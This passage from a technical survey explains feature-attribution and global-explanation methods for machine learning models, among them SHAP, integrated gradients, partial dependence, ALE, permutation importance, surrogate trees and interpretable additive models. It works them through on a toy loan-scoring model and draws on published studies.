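Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these ideas together as SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction with a sum of the form φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. Among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values have all three properties that they required. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness means that a missing feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least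 as much as before, whatever the other features are, its credit doesn't fall. LIME with an unlimited neighbourhood also gave (1, 1, 1) for the approved applicant, but its surrogate put her score at 2.5 instead of 3, which breaks local accuracy.

The formula needs v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. Kernel SHAP, the version for black-box models, turns the calculation into a regression much like LIME's, fitted to the model's average output for each mask. The difference lies in the weights. A mask that keeps k of n features gets the weight

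π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = n, which forces the sum to match both the average score and the applicant's own. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns the Shapley values exactly if it includes every mask. With fewer masks it gives an estimate, and they found that it needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orders did.

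In the worked model, each of the six other masks has weight ⅓, and the best fit is again (1, 1, 1). With 15 features, a mask that keeps or drops just one feature has weight 1/15, while a mask that keeps seven has weight 1/25,740. Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP gives copies that have lost most of the original input as much weight as copies that have lost almost nothing. So SHAP's explanation of a single prediction also depends on how the model treats people very unlike the applicant.

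The Shapley values are unique once the model, the input and v are fixed, but users can still get different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes three reasons: the software samples the masks, it samples the data that replace missing features, and retraining produces a somewhat different model.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

In the worked model the features are independent, so knowing one does not help predict the others. Real features are correlated, so there are two ways to define v(S). The marginal version, also called interventional, draws the missing features from the whole population, independently of the known ones. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them only from people who share the known values.

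Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the smallest example in which this matters. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and x2 is always equal to x1. For the input (1, 1), the guesses and credits are:

| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Guess knowing nothing | ½ | ½ |
| Guess knowing x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
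| Guess knowing x2 = 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Guess knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for x1** | **½** | **¼** |
| **Credit for x2** | **0** | **¼** |

Conditional filling-in gives half of the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program, and they argue that the entered numbers cause the output, however the real characteristics affect one another. On this view, the way to find the effect of one number is to set it and leave the others distributed as they normally are, which is independent filling-in. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling-in and used independent filling-in as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues held that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wanted to stop others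 from trying to improve the software by switching it to conditional filling-in.

The argument for conditional filling-in is that it avoids inputs that never occur. To give x2 no credit, the independent version must use the model's output for (0, 1), values that no applicant has. Suppose a second bank's program uses x2 instead of x1. The two banks treat every real applicant alike, and the conditional version gives them the same explanation, but the independent version gives them opposite ones. Retraining a model can have a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that global rankings of strongly correlated features can flip from one training run to the next.

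In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling-in depends on the purpose, and they tested two cases. Independent filling-in is true to the model and suits an applicant who wants to know how the bank's program treats her, while conditional filling-in is true to the data and suits a scientist who uses the model to learn about the world.

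In a loan experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values treated features as independent. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model such a value equals the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average removes exactly that amount. The result is therefore better evidence for this algebra than for what would help a real applicant, whose features may not change separately.

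In a biology example, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the independent one. They point out that elastic net regression can provide some of the same benefit, because it spreads its weights over correlated genes. A scientist could therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

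Credit for unused features may be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. It still received credit in the conditional values because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. A protected characteristic that a bank has removed from its model could receive credit in the same way if other features reveal it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis would also detect such a relationship.

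*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which fills in the missing features according to what causes what. If two features are correlated because of a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result matches the independent version. If they influence each other, the result matches the conditional version. The method covers both cases with one rule, but it requires causal knowledge that people often lack.

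All of these versions can give credit to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. Suppose that x1 measures a signal plus noise and x2 measures only the same noise. A good model computes x1 − x2 to remove the noise, so x2 gets credit although it has no statistical link to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors, and reports that LIME and integrated gradients give them credit, as does SHAP under both kinds of filling-in. This credit is correct as a description of what the model uses, and misleads only readers who take it as evidence that the feature is related to the outcome.

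In practice, the independent version is more common. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls it standard, and Günther and colleagues say that people mainly use it and that the most popular software computes it.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a method that takes less computation, since software can compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each input. If the worked model's features could take any value between −1 and +1, its gradient would be (1, 2·x3, 2·x2). At (1, 1, 1) the gradient would be (1, 2, 2), the same as LIME's coefficients in a very narrow neighbourhood.

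For the refused applicant (1, 1, −1), the gradient is (1, −2, 2), while her Shapley values are (1, −1, −1). The signs for loan type differ because the two methods measure different things. Her Shapley value of −1 means that flexible repayments lowered her score compared with the average. The gradient of 2 means that moving towards fixed instalments would raise it.

Gradients miss influences that have levelled off. Suppose that a score rises with income up to 1 and then stays flat. For somebody with an income of 2 the gradient is zero, although her income earned her the full point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, add up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

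IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α·(x − x′) ) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline x′ to x. With a baseline income of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives income a credit of 1. The credits for all the features always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The method needs a baseline, and the answer can change completely with it. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), integrated gradients give:

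| Baseline | Its score | Employment | Income | Loan type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each row correctly explains a different comparison. Someone with short employment, irregular earnings and flexible repayments is also approved, because her income and loan match too. Only employment accounts for the difference between the two scores. The baseline (0, 0, 0) gives the same attributions as the Shapley values, but no applicant has those feature values. Averaging over all eight applicants as baselines also gives (1, 1, 1). For images, people often use a black picture as the baseline. This makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the network relies on them.

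Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients have a uniqueness theorem. Janzing and colleagues recount that, among methods that add up gradients along a path, only the one that follows a straight line from the baseline to the input always treats interchangeable features alike. These two exact attribution methods can still disagree. For the function x1²·x2 at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline for both, the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while integrated gradients give ⅔ and ⅓.

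### When attributions do no better than guessing

Attributions can fail to predict what would happen if a feature changed, even in a tiny model, though people often use them for this. Suppose a model's score is x1 − 2·x1·x2, where each feature is −1 or +1 with equal chance. At (1, 1) the score is −1. Feature x1 raises the expected score by 1 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 1 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet changing x1 to −1 would raise the score to +1 and turn a refusal into an approval.

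Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures are unavoidable under fairly mild assumptions. The attribution method must be complete, meaning that the credits add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature gets the credit it would get if its own term were the entire model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof also assumes that the features are continuous, that some of the baseline lies away from the input, and that the model could be any member of a class that allows any behaviour of interest near the input and a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks do.

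Now suppose that someone wants to know which of two ways the model behaves near an input, for example whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. She sees only the attributions, and she may use any rule to decide. Her specificity is the chance that she is right when the first behaviour is the true one, and her sensitivity is the same chance for the second, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

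specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input, since the question concerns only its behaviour nearby. In a one-feature example, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises as 4x up to x = ½ and then falls as 3 − 2x. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases. But near the input, A is rising and B is falling. When the baseline is a whole population, one can adjust the model far from the input until its average output over that population takes any value. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both, so one can't infer the behaviour from the attribution.

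Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem means that the values alone don't justify this conclusion.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then moved single features by up to 10% of their range to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere, both on the direction of the effect and on whether it was large. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

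The direction test put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage by treating a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, the formula gives negative credit to a feature with a positive weight when the applicant's value is below average. Someone who knew the average could correct for this. The same problem probably explains why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum. The image tests were also about single pixels, which few users care about. So the experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem, which covers every possible rule, including corrected ones.

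Despite the theorem, the credits still correctly divide the difference between the output and its average. For linear models they can reveal how the model behaves, and for small enough changes the plain gradient is reliable. One can also always test the model directly by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect whether a model reacts to a 5% change in ten features, over 90% of the time and without false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too steeply. For the refused applicant, a single query is enough to show that her score with fixed instalments is 3.

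### Replies and later theory

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a sum of separate credits cannot describe a highly non-linear model. That understates the theorem, whose counterexamples can be as simple as model B. But *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that credits for single features already fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that credits for groups can succeed. Grouping also helps with interactions. If income and loan type form one group in the worked model, the refused applicant's credits are 1 for employment and −2 for the group, which are the two terms of her score. Finding the groups is the hard part in a large model.

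The kind of switch that misled LIME also affects Shapley values. Amoukou and Brunel proved that even when features are independent, exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that has no effect at the input being explained. Suppose that the score is u when a switch is off and w when it is on, that both positions are equally likely, and that u and w each average zero. For an applicant whose switch is off, the score is u, and w has no effect. But if the clerk learns w before she learns the switch, her guess moves by w/2. This happens in half of the orders, so w receives a credit of w/4. As with LIME, this is an error only if the question is about the model with the switch as it is.

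Günther and colleagues ask more broadly how much an explanation tells a person who already knows the prediction. They start with all the models that person thinks possible and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, which they measure by how well the models in each set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. With independent filling-in, the SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can produce the same SHAP values and still make any predictions for a sample of other people. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative, because a small tree can't fit every pattern of labels and also have the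 required average.

The result holds even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP then recovers each feature's exact contribution at the applicant's own values, but this gives only one point on each curve. Unlimited depth is an extreme assumption. A bank usually knows how deep its trees are, though an outsider who receives only the credits may not. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits, or report how far the input can change while the explanation stays nearly the same. They proved for gradients that the second kind of guarantee can make an uninformative explanation informative, as long as the model's slopes are bounded.

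## Describing the whole model with curves, scores and stand-in models

Knowing how much each feature contributed to one applicant's score may tell you almost nothing about how the model treats other people. To learn that, researchers mainly plot the average score against one feature, measure how much the model's accuracy depends on each feature, or train a readable model to approximate the complex one across all inputs. Each of these three methods leaves something out, and the worked example, score = x1 + 2·x2·x3, is simple enough that we can see exactly what is missing. Some researchers would rather avoid these methods by building models that people can read in full.

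### Average curves and individual curves

Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. To find the partial dependence on income, an analyst gives everyone in the data irregular earnings, leaves their other features as they are, and averages the model's scores. She then gives everyone a steady salary and averages again. In general, for a value v of feature j and N people in the data,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v).

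For a numerical feature she repeats this for many values and draws a curve. In the worked model there are only two values of income and four kinds of applicant:

| Employment | Loan type | Score with irregular earnings | Score with steady salary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | fixed | −1 | 3 | +4 |
| short | fixed | −3 | 1 | +4 |
| long | flexible | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| short | flexible | 1 | −3 | −4 |
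| **Average** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The curve for income is therefore flat, as is the curve for loan type. The curve for employment rises from −1 to 1. Someone who saw only these curves would conclude that the model uses employment alone, although employment never changes a decision.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each row instead of the average. These are called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and their average is the partial dependence. For income, half of the ICE curves rise by four points and half fall by four. They built a similar case from 1,000 simulated observations, in which the outcome rose with one feature when a second feature was positive and fell when the second was negative. They then fitted boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects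 the errors of the earlier ones. The partial dependence was almost flat, but the ICE curves formed a clear cross.

Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained to predict house prices in census tracts around Boston. The average curve declined slightly as the houses got older. When they shifted the ICE curves to a common starting point, the curves fanned out by up to 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested an explanation, because predicted prices rose with age in tracts where the homes had many rooms and fell with age where they had few.

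An analyst can also use ICE curves to check whether a feature interacts with others. If it doesn't, its curves are parallel, and the partial dependence curve alone can't show this. If the curves cross, the feature interacts with at least one other, but the analyst still has to guess which feature to colour the curves by. She can also compute partial dependence for two features at once. For income and loan type this gives 2·x2·x3, the term that the separate curves miss. But with 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to try.

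### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence has a second weakness when features are correlated. Like LIME, it then relies on the model's scores for inputs that never occur.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives an example with two features in which the partial dependence curve is wrong. He drew 200 points close to the line x2 = x1, set the outcome to x1 + x2², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence at x1 = 0.3 averages the tree's output over x2 values from 0 to 1, but the data points near x1 = 0.3 only have x2 values near 0.3. The tree's output was much too high in the empty region above the line, so the curve was too high for small values of x1.

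One fix is to average only over cases whose actual x1 is near 0.3. This avoids the empty region but mixes the effects of the two features. Cases with a high x1 also have a high x2, so the curve for x1 is roughly x1 + x1², which includes the effect of x2.

Apley's own method, accumulated local effects or ALE, averages small differences instead of whole scores:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals, each with about the same number of cases.
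2. For every case in an interval, move the feature to the top of the interval and then to the bottom, leave the other features alone, and subtract the two scores.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and shift the finished curve so that its mean is zero.

Before the shift, the curve at v is

Σ (1/nₖ) Σ [ f(xᵢ with feature j at zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j at zₖ₋₁) ],

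where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, the inner sum over the nₖ cases in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's ends. No case moves further than the width of its interval, so the method needs little extrapolation. And since each difference compares a case with itself, the term x2² cancels out. What remains is the width of the interval, and adding up the widths gives the correct straight line for x1.

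Apley's ALE curves for the tree were close to the truth. He also trained neural networks on 50 noisy versions of the data. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were of little use. ALE evaluates the model twice per case, however fine the intervals, whereas partial dependence evaluates it once per case for every point on the curve.

Opposite effects can still cancel in ALE. In the worked model, where the features are independent, the average effect of income is zero under ALE too. When interacting features are correlated, the two methods can give different curves, and it is hard to say which is better. Apley's example is the product x1·x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x1 is flat. For ALE, the slope at x1 is the average of x2 among cases with that value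 of x1, which is ρ·x1. Accumulating this slope gives the curve ρ(x1² − 1)/2. (Apley's paper omits the ½, but his definition requires it.) With a positive correlation, the ALE curve is U-shaped. It correctly describes what tends to happen to real cases as x1 changes, but it could suggest that x1 has a curved effect of its own. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because nobody should interpret either curve without the interaction.

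### Importance by shuffling

Importance scores measure the size of a feature's influence and ignore its direction, so opposite effects don't cancel. Breiman introduced the best-known score, permutation importance, for random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that people get one another's values, and measures how much the model's error rises:

importance of j = (1/N) · Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

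Here yᵢ is the true outcome for person i, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference between the outcome and the score.

Suppose the true outcome equals the worked model's score, so the model makes no errors before the shuffle. With enough data, shuffling a feature gives half the applicants the opposite value. For employment, this changes their scores by 2, so their squared error is 4 and the average over all applicants is 2. For income or loan type, it changes their scores by 4, so their squared error is 16 and the average is 8.

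| Shuffled column | Rise in squared error | Rise in share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2 | 0 |
| Income | 8 | ½ |
| Loan type | 8 | ½ |
| Income and loan type together, as pairs | 8 | ½ |

Income and loan type have the highest scores, although partial dependence showed no effect for either. The scores don't show whether a steady salary helps or hurts. They also don't show that the two features matter only in combination, unless the analyst shuffles them together as well. The last row gives the pair a joint score of 8, not the 16 obtained by adding their separate scores, because each separate score includes the whole interaction.

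Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). For a model that predicts perfectly, with squared error and independent features, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance left in the score when all the other features are known. In the worked model, that variance is 1 for employment and 4 for each other feature.

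Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer to divide the error after shuffling by the error before it, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the error. The ratio is undefined for a model without errors, and otherwise it depends on how noisy the outcome is. Adding noise with a variance of 2 to the worked model's outcomes gives ratios of 2, 5 and 5. Fisher and colleagues also replace Breiman's single random shuffle with an average over all pairs of people, so the result doesn't depend on a particular shuffle. When that takes too long, analysts can repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.

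### What shuffling does to correlated features

Shuffling creates impossible cases for the same reason partial dependence does. Suppose the bank's applicants always choose the loan that matches their income, so x2 = x3. Every real applicant then scores x1 + 2 and gets the loan. Shuffling income still raises the squared error by 8, entirely because it creates applicants whose loans don't match their incomes.

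*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses a simulation to show how permuting correlated features can produce a wrong ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, and the first five each had a weight of 1. The first two were correlated at 0.9, and the rest were independent. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases ranked the correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked all the features correctly. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to make odd predictions where it has no training data.

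Hooker and Mentch then looked at a forest trained on two correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree used an average from the nearest data in one direction or the other, depending on the splits it had made elsewhere. The forest's output in those corners therefore depended on the irrelevant feature, and shuffling that feature raised the error. In neural networks, the outputs in the corners varied a lot from one training run to the next.

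Borgonovo and colleagues found much larger distortions in a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, trained on the Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so with that feature shuffled the model did much worse than guessing the average price for every house. They then converted the features to a normal scale, predicted each feature from the others, shuffled only the part that the prediction missed, and converted the result back. This reduced the increase in error from 220 to about 0.7 for the zoning feature and from 95 to 0.65 for the crime rate. Tax and access to highways became the most important features.

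The forest was the least affected model in these experiments, whereas linear models had no problem in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. The interaction terms probably explain the difference. A product of two features can become very large for an impossible house, but a forest's predictions always stay within the range of its training prices because it averages them.

Once the shuffle is restricted, the score measures only what a feature adds to the others. For the applicants whose income and loan type always match, the restricted importance of income is zero. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that, in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the correct restricted importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033. Analysts can also remove or shuffle a feature and then train a new model. Hooker and Mentch found that these approaches gave about the same ranking as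 restricted shuffling. When they tried one of them on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature went from important to quite unimportant.

In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) regard this drop as a distortion just as serious as extrapolation. They argue that if a linear model multiplies a feature by 1, the feature has the same effect on the model's output whether or not another feature moves with it. They add that the correlation may disappear if people later control the two features separately. Their importance score adds up small effects along paths through the data and measures how much the totals vary. It avoids empty regions without lowering the importance of correlated features. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a different ALE-based score and found that it gave the correlated pair the same importance as the three independent features.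 They treat this result as a failure to reflect the correlation, but it is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard.

As with missing features in Shapley values, the purpose of the analysis can settle the disagreement. A bank that wants to know which columns it could stop collecting needs the restricted score, while an auditor who wants to know which numbers move the model's output needs a score that correlation doesn't lower. The software described in *xplainfi* (2026) also includes an intermediate score, which preserves a feature's relationship with some of the other features and breaks it with the rest. An analyst unsure whether extrapolation matters for a particular model can compute both kinds of score, and *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for the same problem.

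### Importance across many good models

An importance score describes one model, and another model that fits the data equally well can have a different score for the same column. Suppose a bank records income type in two columns that always agree. Shuffling the first column raises the squared error by 8 for a model that uses it and by 0 for a model that uses the second column instead.

Fisher and colleagues therefore compute a range for how much models rely on a feature. They collect all the models of a given type whose error is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. They call this the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The lowest and highest reliance on the feature within the set are its *model class reliance*. Developers can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy if even the highest value is low, but every accurate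 model of that type needs it if even the lowest value is high.

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they trained flexible models to predict the scores and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

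### Replacing the whole model

A global surrogate covers all inputs, unlike LIME's local surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers use "surrogate" to mean a fast imitation of a slow simulation, which may be just as hard to understand as the original.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN is still a good example of how to build a readable one. Craven (1996) treats the extraction of a readable model as an ordinary learning problem, except that the network supplies the answers. The algorithm grows a decision tree from the top:

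1. **Generate cases.** At each node, TREPAN collects the training cases that reach it. If there are too few, it makes up more that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node, drawing their values from the distributions in the training data.
2. **Ask the network.** The network classifies all the cases. The true outcomes play no part.
3. **Choose a test.** TREPAN looks for the test that best separates the network's classes. A test can have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", such as two out of long employment, steady salary and fixed instalments. One such test can replace several ordinary splits.
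4. **Choose the next node.** For each unfinished node, TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. It expands the node with the highest product.
5. **Stop.** A node becomes a leaf when nearly all of its cases belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing when it reaches the size limit.

The first step is TREPAN's main advantage over learning a tree from the data. An ordinary tree has fewer cases to learn from after every split, but TREPAN can always generate more.

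In *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted a tree from a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the tree was as accurate as the network. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the tree and the network may be wrong on different days.

Later methods changed how the cases are chosen and what form the surrogate takes. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) also trains a tree on made-up inputs, but draws them from a joint model of all the features, which should produce fewer impossible cases. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) extracts rules on two levels. Each outer rule picks out a group, and its inner rules describe what the model does there. For the worked model, one outer rule would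 cover applicants who want fixed instalments, with inner rules that approve those who have a salary and refuse the others. A second outer rule would cover applicants who want flexible repayments, with the inner rules' decisions reversed.

How well a surrogate does depends on its form and on what it imitates:

| Surrogate of the worked model | Variance of the score explained (R²) | Agreement on decisions |
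|---|---|---|
| Constant score of 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Best linear model: x1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Tree with four leaves, on income and loan type | 0.8 | 100% |
| Tree with eight leaves | 1 | 100% |

The best linear surrogate uses only x1, employment. It explains a fifth of the score's variance, because employment accounts for 1 of the total 5 and the interaction for the other 4. It predicts the decisions no better than a coin toss. The four-leaf tree reproduces every decision but misses the effect of employment on the score. An eight-leaf tree reproduces every decision and score, but it does so by giving each of the eight applicants a separate leaf.

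For larger models, there is usually the same trade-off between a surrogate that people can read and one that matches the model nearly everywhere. Raising the limit on the surrogate's size increases fidelity, but eventually makes the surrogate as hard to follow as the original. A surrogate with a poorly chosen form can also be inaccurate despite being short. This is true of the linear surrogate, and making it more precise wouldn't help.

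An algorithm may also fail to find a good surrogate that exists. Tree algorithms, including TREPAN, usually choose one test at a time. In the worked model, no single feature is useful as a first test, because half of the applicants on either side of the test get the loan. The algorithm may then start with employment by chance, and it would need eight leaves where four would be enough. The surrogate would still be correct, but readers would think that employment matters for the decision.

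### Models that people can read as a whole

A developer can avoid needing a stand-in by training a readable model instead. Generalized additive models have the additive form described earlier and learn the shape of each feature's curve from the data. Extended versions add a few interactions between pairs of features, each of which can be plotted as a coloured grid. A purely additive model trained on the worked model's scores would capture only the effect of x1, but adding one pairwise interaction would make it exact.

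*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a study of pneumonia patients, made such models well known. It began with a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a system that learned rules from the same data had found that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers couldn't tell what other patterns like this the network had learned, so they decided not to use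 it on patients.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included some pairs of features, trained on data from about 14,000 patients. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than random forests (84.6%) and logistic regression (84.3%). Its term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had, and so did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Because the model is a sum, a doctor can correct the asthma term without changing the others. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since the terms for related features could then include part of its effect.

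The example shows a benefit of readable models, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. The model correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals were giving, and only someone who knew about that care could see why the prediction was dangerous. A partial dependence curve for the neural network might also have shown the drop for asthma. But the additive model's curves are the model itself, so they can't be wrong about what it does, and changing a curve changes the predictions.

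Additive models can also serve as surrogates. Hooker and Mentch cite work by Tan and others, who trained additive models to imitate neural networks and found that these models represented the networks' overall behaviour better than methods that combine local explanations.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that surrogates and similar explanations should not be used where mistakes can seriously harm people. She says an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

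COMPAS is one of Rudin's examples. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and inferred from the weight for race that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend nonlinearly on age, in which case the linear model could attribute some of the effect of age to race. The journalists found a dependence on race in their surrogate, which COMPAS may or may not share.

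She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns, once the data is well prepared. For instance, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Her theoretical argument rests on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost equally accurate. If this set is very large, it probably includes some simple models. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for an important decision if a readable model does as well. As a weaker alternative, she proposes requiring developers selling a black box to report how accurate a readable model is on the same problem.

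Rudin's claim about faithfulness is too strong, because the four-leaf tree is simpler than the worked model and matches all of its decisions. Rudin could answer that the bank should then use the tree, which is a fair point if the bank needs only the decisions. Her argument also applies less well to methods that don't imitate the model. *Methods Overview* accepts her concern about SHAP and LIME but holds that counterfactuals, and curves for a single case, faithfully report the model's real outputs. Such methods describe the model correctly but incompletely.

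The Rashomon set can also weaken the case for readable models. *Methods Overview* notes that several models may be equally accurate but have different interpretations, so it is unclear which one to interpret. A readable model still shows how a bank that uses it reaches its decisions. But a scientist who wants to learn about the world can't assume that the model's curves are right, because an equally accurate model may have different ones.

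Breiman held the older view about accuracy, writing that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" (quoted by Goldstein and colleagues). For tabular data, the evidence since then mostly favours Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In Borgonovo and colleagues' tests on Boston house prices, the regression with interactions explained about 92% of the variance, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. However, that test used only about 100 houses, and a regression with every pair of its 13 features has 78 interaction terms, which few people would call readable. Shuffling also distorted this model's importance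 scores more than those of the other models.

So a bank or a hospital with data in a table has good reason to try a readable model first, and should want evidence of a real gain in accuracy before it accepts a black box. The same evidence doesn't extend to images and text, where a single pixel or word means little and a curve for each would explain little. Researchers have built other kinds of partly readable models for images, and *Methods Overview* describes one, ProtoViT, that classifies a picture by adding up its similarities to typical training images. A person can check which images it used but can't see how its neural network computes the similarities.

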